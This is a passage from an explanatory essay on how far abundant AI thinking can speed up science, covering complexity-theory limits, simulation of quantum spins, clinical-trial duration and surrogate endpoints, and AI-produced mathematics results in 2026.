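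A more natural example is chess on an n-by-n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. But their theorem only describes how the time grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't show how hard chess is on the ordinary eight-by-eight board.

A proof in November 2026 gave an unusually exact limit for multiplying two tables of numbers, a step in much scientific computing. For tables with n rows and n columns, the school method takes n³ multiplications. Bill Gasarch's blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, then proved that any method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the entries needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications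 or divisions. For tables a thousand numbers wide, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the school method.

Even this limit applies to only one kind of method. The proof doesn't cover methods that work directly on the binary digits of the entries. Gasarch expects the same limit to hold for those, although he had not expected anyone to prove the first limit.

### Limits that people only believe in

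Proofs like these are rare, and for problems like the one about Facebook, computer scientists rely on a conjecture. They call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have a fast method, and NP contains those whose answers a computer can check fast. Finding a group of mutual friends is one of tens of thousands of NP problems linked so that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. Most experts think no such method exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody had proved it as of the start of December 2026.

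Three related beliefs about how quickly certain problems can be solved turned out to be false in October 2026. Anthropic found slightly faster ways to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero and to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. OpenAI and Anthropic both found a faster method for 3-SAT, the problem of whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three yes/no unknowns, can all be true together. This refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of unknowns and c is some fixed number above zero. About two years earlier, Gasarch had explained why he held all three beliefs in a note he later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his reasons for each was that many people had tried to find a faster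 method and failed.

These results support the argument that failed attempts are weak evidence of a limit. But the limits didn't move far. Checking a list for three numbers that add up to zero used to take about n² steps and now takes about n^1.9992, which saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers. The new time for 3-SAT is roughly

2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

with an unspecified constant multiplying the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when there are about 10^77 unknowns. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the method will never beat the software people already use. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, as he explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).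 Anyone who had made practical plans around the old limits could keep them.

Experts have hardly changed their minds about P ≠ NP itself. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his confidence in it fell from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis failed, then rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a similar statement about arithmetic. They showed that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a particular sum of products of the numbers in a table.

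Fortnow doesn't expect people or machines to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including every neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. A reader called Patrick replied on Computational Complexity that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months. He added that people could once have made Fortnow's argument about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. The November proof about the permanent also ruled out infinitely many methods. So Patrick seems right that Fortnow is too confident about the timing, though that is no reason to expect a proof soon.

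### Fifty spins

Physicists often know the exact law and still can't calculate what it predicts. Measuring an electron's spin in a chosen direction gives either up or down. Quantum mechanics describes one spin with two numbers, one for each result. Two spins need four numbers, for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Each additional spin doubles the count, so n spins need 2^n numbers.

At 16 bytes per number, fifty spins need

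2^50 × 16 = 1.8 × 10^16 bytes

or 18 petabytes, enough to fill 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Three hundred spins need 2 × 10^90 numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. No improvement in computers will make it possible to write all of these numbers down. But a physicist usually wants only a few results, such as the total energy or how magnetic the material is, and there are several ways to get those without the full list.

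Some cases have a structure that makes them easier to compute. If the spins are interchangeable and start in the same state, only the number that point up matters. Describing 300 spins then takes 301 numbers, one for each count from 0 to 300.

Approximation works for many other cases. When each spin in a chain is strongly linked only to those nearby, physicists can replace the full list with two small tables per spin. With tables of 100 by 100, a chain of 300 spins needs 300 × 2 × 100 × 100, or six million numbers, which fit on a phone. This approximation is often extremely accurate for the lowest-energy state of a chain with a spectral gap. It becomes less accurate when distant spins become linked, as they tend to when a chain changes over time.

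Approximation also overturned a well-known claim about what ordinary computers couldn't do. In 2019 Google took 200 seconds to run a random calculation on a quantum chip with 53 qubits, which behave like spins. Google estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang did a comparable calculation in about 15 hours on 512 ordinary graphics processors. Their calculation could be approximate because more than 99% of the chip's output was noise.

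A quantum computer with 300 reliable qubits could hold the state of 300 spins without writing out the numbers that describe it. But measuring the qubits gives only 300 yes/no results and destroys the state, so physicists have to repeat the calculation and take averages. A quantum computer should work well for following how spins change over time, but finding their lowest-energy state is probably too hard in general even for a quantum computer. At the top of his blog, Aaronson warns that such machines won't solve hard problems by trying every answer at once.

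The last option is to run the experiment, which avoids the computation but means waiting for laboratory work again. In 2012 Stefan Trotzky and his colleagues in Munich watched clouds of very cold atoms settle after a disturbance, and followed them for longer than the best calculations covered.

### Two results on one day

OpenAI released two results on 24 November 2026 that together show how a limit can rule out one way of reaching a goal without making the goal unreachable. Both concern linear programming, which companies use to plan production, deliveries and much else. Suppose a bakery has to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with limited flour and oven time. On a graph with loaves on one axis and cakes on the other, each limit is a straight line. The plans that stay within every limit form a polygon, and the most profitable plan is at one of its corners. With more products, the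 polygon becomes a polyhedron with one dimension per product.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at any corner and moves along an edge to a better one, until no neighbouring corner is better. The walk can be short even when there are a huge number of corners. A cube in 50 dimensions has 100 sides and about 10^15 corners, but you can get from any corner to any other along at most 50 edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions, as they are for the cube. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but it exceeded n − d by only about 2%.

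People therefore turned to the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the shortest path never has more edges than some fixed polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010. OpenAI's paper disproves it by showing that, for any power of n, some polyhedron has two corners more than that many edges apart. No rule for choosing edges can find a short path between those corners, because none exists.

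The other result was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had found a fast method in 1979. He enclosed the possible plans in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and shrank it step by step instead of walking along edges. But his method can take more arithmetic steps when the data has more digits, so the bakery might need more steps if it measured its flour to the milligram. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of products and limits.

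The two results are compatible because the new algorithm doesn't have to stay on the edges. It can't just walk along them from an arbitrary corner, since on some polyhedra that would take too many steps. It also can't be a standard interior-point method, which cuts through the inside of the polyhedron using a formula that keeps it away from the sides. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) cites proofs that these methods aren't strongly polynomial.

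Short walks exist if steps can leave the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) allows steps across the inside, in any direction that an edge could take if you moved the sides of the polyhedron without tilting them. The number of steps needed is then at most about m² log m, where m is the number of equations that describe the polyhedron. The existence of a short walk doesn't guarantee a fast way to find one.

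The disproof matters even less in practice than in theory. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polyhedron in the disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real simplex software also shifts the limits very slightly before it starts. These shifts are harmless in practice, since a bakery can still use a plan that assumes a gram more flour than it has. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts is fast.

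### Can some things be predicted only by running them?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist, thinks many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find the outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, it turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle column looks as random as coin tosses. When Wolfram offered prizes for results about this column in 2019, nobody knew how to find the colour of a distant cell in it without working through the earlier rows.

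But a complicated pattern can have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, which produces a pattern of nested triangles. Comparing two twenty-digit binary numbers is enough to find the colour of any cell in the millionth row. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some processes have no great shortcut, but the irreducibility of a particular process is usually a conjecture, like P ≠ NP.

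Critics also object that answering a useful question rarely requires following the whole process. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas tank without following each molecule. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea in the 2000s on the 256 simplest rules of Wolfram's kind. For 240 of them, they could merge groups of cells into larger cells that also followed a simple rule. One of these was Rule 110, which can imitate any computer program, so no general shortcut can predict it in full detail. They failed for the other 16, including Rule 30. The critics therefore seem to be right about most cases but not all. Chaotic weather is a practical exception, because its fine details affect what people want to know.

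Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps, but not a minimum time for each one. Astronomers can simulate a million years of planetary motion in far less than a million years, even if they have to calculate every orbit.

### Hard in the worst case

Most theorems about difficulty concern the worst case, the hardest problem of each size, which scientists rarely need to solve. Facebook, for example, limits each member to 5,000 friends, and most people have far fewer. Anyone with fewer than 299 friends can't belong to a group of 300 mutual friends, so a program can remove them, then remove everyone who now has fewer than 299 friends left, and so on. The few members who remain may be easy to search. Chip designers also routinely solve logic problems with millions of unknowns, although 3-SAT, a standard form of such problems, is as hard in the worst case as anything in NP. Fortnow points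 out that software could work well on every problem people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow to use.

Protein folding shows that a worst-case theorem can be misleading about the cases found in nature. In 1998 two groups proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is as hard as any problem in NP, even in a simplified model where the protein sits on a grid. This didn't rule out a program like AlphaFold, because the theorem covers every possible chain, while living things mostly contain chains that fold reliably, often within seconds. Evolution tended to eliminate the others.

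Codes are different, because their designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. In November, Fortnow asked on Computational Complexity what else anyone could do with P = NP that they can't already do by other means. A month later he suggested that it would help to cure diseases. People who design new drugs or materials search among things that evolution never tried, so they may meet more hard cases than people who study what already exists.

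Physical systems can fail to solve hard cases too. In some magnetic alloys, called spin glasses, each atom's neighbours pull its spin in conflicting directions, and finding the lowest-energy arrangement is as hard as any problem in NP. Real samples don't seem to reach that arrangement either, and stay in others for as long as anyone has watched them. A physicist who wants to know how such an alloy behaves therefore doesn't need to compute the lowest-energy one.

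## How fast could medical research go?

Nobody can yet calculate what a new drug will do to a whole human body, so researchers have to give it to people and wait. They usually test it in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, presumably for all the phases together. Years of laboratory work come before the trials, and AI may speed up that work more than the trials themselves.

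### From three years to under four months

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, for figures on how much AI speeds up research, and found 20 in 16 publications. Most speedups were either below threefold or very large, meaning above tenfold for laboratory work and above fiftyfold for cognitive work. They considered a twofold speedup realistic for the AI systems of the time. For much more capable future systems, they assumed speedups of 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for cognitive ones.

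The large figures come from narrow tasks that suit machines. One robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days. A person, at about half a day per experiment, would have taken roughly 40 times as long. But the robot handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock, so the individual experiments didn't go 40 times faster. Someone who needs the result of one experiment before planning the next would gain much less.

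Hebenstreit and colleagues then imagined a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, made up of nine months of handling and three months of waiting for something like cell growth. With the most capable AI, the thinking takes about a week and the handling about eleven days, but the waiting still takes three months. The whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. As Amdahl's law implies, the waiting grows from 8% of the project to 83%. The result depends heavily on the assumed three months of waiting. With one month of waiting, the project would go 21 times faster, and with six months, it would go less than six times faster.

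They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply these factors to a project each had led. The projects had lasted six years on average. All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too optimistic. Seven of the eight thought the same about the figures for forming hypotheses and running experiments. They were more open to large gains in writing and paperwork. All eight expected the time scientists take to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people can't establish how fast future machines would be, but they know what took time in their own projects. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to wait three months after a treatment to see its effect.

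Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of replacing biological experiments with simulations, or using AI to reduce the number needed. They say that either could shorten the remaining three months. Their estimate therefore covers how much faster today's methods could go, and doesn't rule out reaching the same knowledge by another route.

### How many patients, for how long?

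A phase 3 trial often counts events, such as heart attacks, and can end once there have been enough of them. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives a standard formula for the number, which the statistician David Schoenfeld worked out. When half the patients get the treatment, it is

4 × (a + b)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the event rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. Setting a to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the treatment does nothing. Setting b to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For a drug that cuts the event rate by a fifth, HR is 0.8, so the trial needs

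4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 844 events

If 2% of untreated patients have the event each year, a trial of 10,000 patients will have about 180 events a year, 100 in the untreated half and 80 in the treated half, and will take 4.7 years. The table also gives the time for weaker and stronger drugs.

| Cut in event rate | Events needed | Time with 10,000 patients | Time with 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
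| 10% | 3,783 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 844 | 4.7 years | 5.6 months |
| 50% | 88 | 7 months | 3 weeks |

These times assume that every patient starts on the same day and that the drug takes full effect immediately, so three weeks is optimistic. Enrolling more patients shortens a trial, much as using more water could shorten the search for proton decay. A more effective drug also shortens it. But once a good treatment exists, a new drug usually has to beat it, and then events accumulate more slowly and there is less room for improvement.

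Enrolling more patients in a trial can't reveal a harm before it happens. From the 1940s, doctors gave millions of pregnant women DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to try to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were between 15 and 22 when they fell ill. Even if a trial had enrolled every pregnant woman in America, almost none of these cancers would have appeared in its first ten years.

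### What 106,000 women could show

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening ran into both problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, radiologists read the scans with AI support. For the other half, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. AI support cut the reading work by 44%. But the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings, and counting them meant waiting two years after each scan.

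Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a fall of 12%. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did. A trial would need about 2,600 interval cancers to have a 90% chance of detecting a true 12% fall, by Schoenfeld's formula. This one had 175, so it would have needed about 1.6 million women, and the researchers would still have had to wait two years.

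The trial showed much sooner that radiologists with AI support found more cancers at the screening itself, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers may not save lives, because some of the extra ones might never have made anyone ill. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on them is unknown.

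### Measuring something sooner

Cancers found at screening are a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Good surrogates save years. For example, doctors can measure how much virus remains in the blood and tell within weeks whether an HIV drug works, instead of waiting to see whether patients develop AIDS.

Relying on a bad surrogate measure can kill people. Patients who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They had no proof that this prevented deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, and a trial called CAST began testing it in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for 1,498 patients, about half of whom took one of two such drugs. After ten months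 on average, the patients on the drugs had died 2.5 times as often as those on placebo, and the researchers stopped giving the drugs. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which counting extra beats more accurately would not have revealed.

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers ran the trial because earlier safety data had hinted at this danger. Careful reading of old data was therefore enough to make them suspect the danger, but they needed a trial to find out whether it was real.

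Researchers have to compare a surrogate with the real outcome in earlier trials before they can trust it, and a drug that works in a new way may break the link between the two. Surrogates therefore help least with the first drug of a new kind. Much of the remaining delay has little to do with science. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. She blames trial data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process. She also cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers, where US regulators usually accept surrogates, attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours, where regulators accept them only about half the time.

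### Infecting volunteers

In a human challenge trial, vaccine researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. In Oxford, about a hundred volunteers swallowed typhoid bacteria for a trial published in 2017. Within two weeks, 77% of the unvaccinated volunteers had typhoid, compared with 35% of those who had received a new vaccine. An ordinary trial in a place where one person in a hundred catches typhoid each year would need thousands of people and a year or more to produce as many cases. The World Health Organization recommended the vaccine in 2018, before the end of the large field trials, which later showed that it protected children even better.

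The Oxford team could deliberately infect volunteers because antibiotics cure typhoid. This is much harder to justify when no reliable treatment exists, and results from healthy young adults may not apply to the old and sick. Preparing such a trial also takes time. Britain's first Covid-19 challenge study infected its first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the country had started vaccinating people. Deliberate infection is not an option for diseases such as Alzheimer's, which develop over decades and have no known pathogen.

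### Eleven months to a Covid-19 vaccine

Companies normally study the results of one trial phase before they pay for the next. In 2020 the makers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the phases and manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March and began its phase 3 trial on 27 July. Pfizer and BioNTech began their first trial on 23 April and their large trial on 27 July, and announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked. Britain authorised it on 2 December. The United States authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

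Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days out of eleven months, so faster thinking at that stage would have saved at most two days. More thinking in earlier years might have helped, since the design relied on long research into related viruses and RNA vaccines. The trials were fast partly because the virus was spreading quickly. Among some 43,000 people in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill. Cases of a slowly developing disease wouldn't have appeared at that rate. Overlapping the trial phases doesn't shorten any single phase.

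Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If none of 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 7,300, at the usual 95% confidence. AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a different method, caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 recipients. Because the clots were so rare, doctors discovered the risk only in early 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

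### Testing on something other than people

Animals and cells are cheaper and faster to study than people, but the results don't always hold in people. In 2006 six men in London received a new antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. Within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs, though they survived. Researchers later traced the reaction to a difference between human and monkey immune cells, and developed tests on human cells that can detect the danger. This was a soft limit, but researchers learned what to test for only after the men fell ill.

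An accurate enough computer model would avoid both the delay and the danger. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", but they still have far to go. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene. He thinks such models will first need much better measurements of how real cells change over time.

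Even an excellent animal model may not shorten the final trial. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests in them predict so well which drugs will work that almost 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. But fractures are uncommon, so the trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. They cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

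### Approving first and watching afterwards

If a treatment is easy to stop, regulators could approve it on early evidence and withdraw it if harm appears. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that monitoring has to continue after approval in any case, because medicine often produces surprises outside controlled trials.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows the risk of relying on this. US regulators approved it in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those on an older painkiller, but its maker, Merck, argued that the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after another trial found that it about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Researchers later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States,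 harm that withdrawing the drug couldn't undo.

The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine were so unusual that doctors noticed them within a few months. Rofecoxib, an arthritis drug, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common enough in elderly patients that the extra cases were harder to notice. Better analysis of medical records might have caught the problem earlier. But patients who choose a new drug differ from those who don't, so without random assignment it is hard to tell whether the drug caused their heart attacks.

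### A century of medicine in a decade?

Dario Amodei, a former biology researcher who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI systems smarter than Nobel prizewinners would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. He also thinks much more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and they could often have been made sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

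Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both are at least a hundred times the normal pace. These views are consistent if every round of experiments has a fixed minimum length. If a round takes a year, nobody would have any results in the first eleven months, however many projects were under way, but after ten years researchers could have completed ten rounds on thousands of problems. Amodei expects a drug to get through its trials in about a year, which would leave time for ten generations of drugs in a decade, each drawing on the results of the last, compared with only one at today's 7.5 years.

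He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The table supports this, since a trial of a drug that halves the event rate needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. He also says that regulators could arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would have meant accepting less evidence of safety, because the two doses were three or four weeks apart and US regulators wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after the second. Accepting less might have been right, since the disease was killing around ten thousand people a day by the end of 2020, but it would have changed what the trials had to show as well as how long they took.

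Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She is right that a drug can be very likely to work and still need a long trial, as with osteoporosis drugs. But the two are partly linked, because a drug with a stronger effect needs a shorter trial. How much AI shortens trials will depend on how many of the drugs it designs are that strong. Teslo adds that to design them, AI will need much more data from people, which only trials can supply.

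Other biologists also object more to the timetable than to the goal. McCarty points out that inserting DNA into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. He thinks researchers can shorten some of these times, for instance by replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides about twice as fast. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotech company NewLimit, told the news site Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Transformer also notes that no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026. That is weak evidence against Amodei, because a drug that takes 7.5 years to test would have had to enter trials by early 2019 to reach the market by then.

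Amodei's boldest prediction is that people could live to about 150. Nobody could confirm this directly within ten years, because someone who is 70 today would have to live another 80 years. He acknowledges that researchers would need reliable early measures of ageing. These measures would be surrogate endpoints for an outcome nobody has observed, so no earlier trial could show whether they work.

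### Which delays could be hard limits?

Administrative delays are the least rigid limit on medical research. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Ethics committees take between 50 and 138 days on average. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee agrees, and the organisers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this process is about twice as fast as in the United States. A lot of this work is reading and checking, so applying more thinking could speed it up if institutions allowed it.

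Trials can produce clear results sooner with more patients, stronger treatments or more precise measurements, but there may not be enough patients. In 2018 doctors in Boston gave a girl with Batten disease, a fatal brain disorder, a drug they had designed for her mutation. They had no second patient to compare her with, so they compared her seizures before and after treatment. More thinking can't supply the patients for a large trial of such a drug, though understanding the mutation well enough may make one unnecessary.

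People choose to accept ethical delays. Researchers could learn a great deal by infecting volunteers with incurable diseases, but societies forbid it. New treatments can sometimes remove the reason for such a rule, as antibiotics did for typhoid. Otherwise, people may have good reason to keep the rule for ever, and someone forecasting the speed of research should probably take it as seriously as a law of nature.

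Biological delays are the best candidates for a hard limit, but even DES is a less clear case than it seems. In 1953 a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women in Chicago found that DES didn't prevent miscarriages, so doctors had a good reason to stop prescribing it 18 years before anyone knew about the cancers. Many of the daughters also had patches of abnormal tissue that doctors could have found earlier, though few of these became cancerous.

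A biological delay would be a hard limit only if no early measurement in patients, animals or models could predict the later harm well enough. Damage that builds up steadily would probably leave early signs, but damage that starts only after years of use might not. Extrapolating from the first six months would then be as misleading as using RIKEN's warmer tests to predict how its catalyst would behave in the cold. Doctors also can't examine a living body in full detail, because measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it. How good a prediction has to be depends on the patient. Someone with months to live can ignore a risk ten years away, but a healthy person considering a new daily pill may want evidence that only ten years of use can provide.

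## What has happened where thinking has already become cheap?

Until recently, people could only forecast what abundant thinking would do to science. By late 2026, a few hundred dollars could buy a serious machine attempt at an open problem in mathematics, while most laboratories had much the same instruments as two years earlier and people read no faster. This is a natural experiment, a change that nobody arranged as a test but that still lets us compare fields. The comparison is imperfect because the fields also differ in other ways. But if slow physical steps hold research back, mathematics should have sped up most and laboratory work least.

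### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the paper very roughly estimates would cost $100 to $1,000. If every failure cost as much as a success, the total cost per result, including failures, was about eleven times that.

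That is still cheap compared with what OpenAI had spent a month earlier to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That solution took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Nearly all the October results came from one agent and one prompt.

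One of them concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in narrowing slivers at the edges. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

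The model made no progress on the other 3,600 or so problems, but that is little reason to think they mark hard limits, because three hours is very little effort, even for a fast model. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis and had settled two famous questions about linear programming. OpenAI had solved none of these in October.

AI may have succeeded mostly by clearing a backlog of easier problems. Mathematics has many more open problems than people with time to work on them, and some may have needed only someone to combine known techniques patiently. If AI has mostly been solving problems like these, the pace will drop when they run out. The Riemann paper partly fits this explanation, since its main contribution was to make two existing methods work together. But the problem did not look easy beforehand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech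 and colleagues quote, writes that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

### Records without explanations

The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be if each point has at most a certain number of links and can reach every other point within a certain number of steps. With three links and two steps, a point has three neighbours and each of those has two more, so the network can have at most

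1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points

A network with exactly ten points exists, so nobody can beat that record. With three links and ten steps, the same count gives a limit of 3,070 points, but the largest network known in 2024 had 1,250.

Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of two limits: the number of links per node and the number of steps between any two nodes. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the 126 cells, an average of 2.4 for each cell that changed. He warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase. A gain of one node also counts the same as a gain of a thousand. Still, these searches run entirely on computers, and a program can check a new network almost at once, so this is the kind of problem where abundant thinking should help most.

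The search for unusual elliptic curves sped up in a similar way. An elliptic curve is an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve there crosses it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Similar steps give infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all its solutions this way. This curve has rank 1, and most curves have rank 0 or 1.

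Noam Elkies of Harvard found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and 18 years passed before he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and then 31. Anthropic's model Claude took only days to beat the old record, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November people had searched about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32.

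Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves come from a technique Elkies developed in 2006, which finds them by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several more surfaces that work about as well. But nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, and Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering that question will take a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes sees "not even a hint" that anyone has a method for making ranks as high as they like.

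This could be because AI is better at searching than at having new ideas. It could also be because only three months had passed since August, and because people competing on a leaderboard have more reason to look for curves than for theorems.

### Who reads the proofs?

Finding the proofs in the October release took less time than reading them will. Mathematicians will probably need months to work through them, according to Scientific American. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI had translated 300 of the results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 8 October, OpenAI had removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others.

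Even with Lean, somebody has to check that the computer verified the statement mathematicians had asked about. The papers also depend on one another. In one, the model proves a new hard limit: no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this about whole-number solutions since 1970. The 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release, so a careful reader has to work through all three.

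Some of the papers are also badly written. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin" (quoted by the account theHigherGeometer on the social network Mathstodon, 2026).

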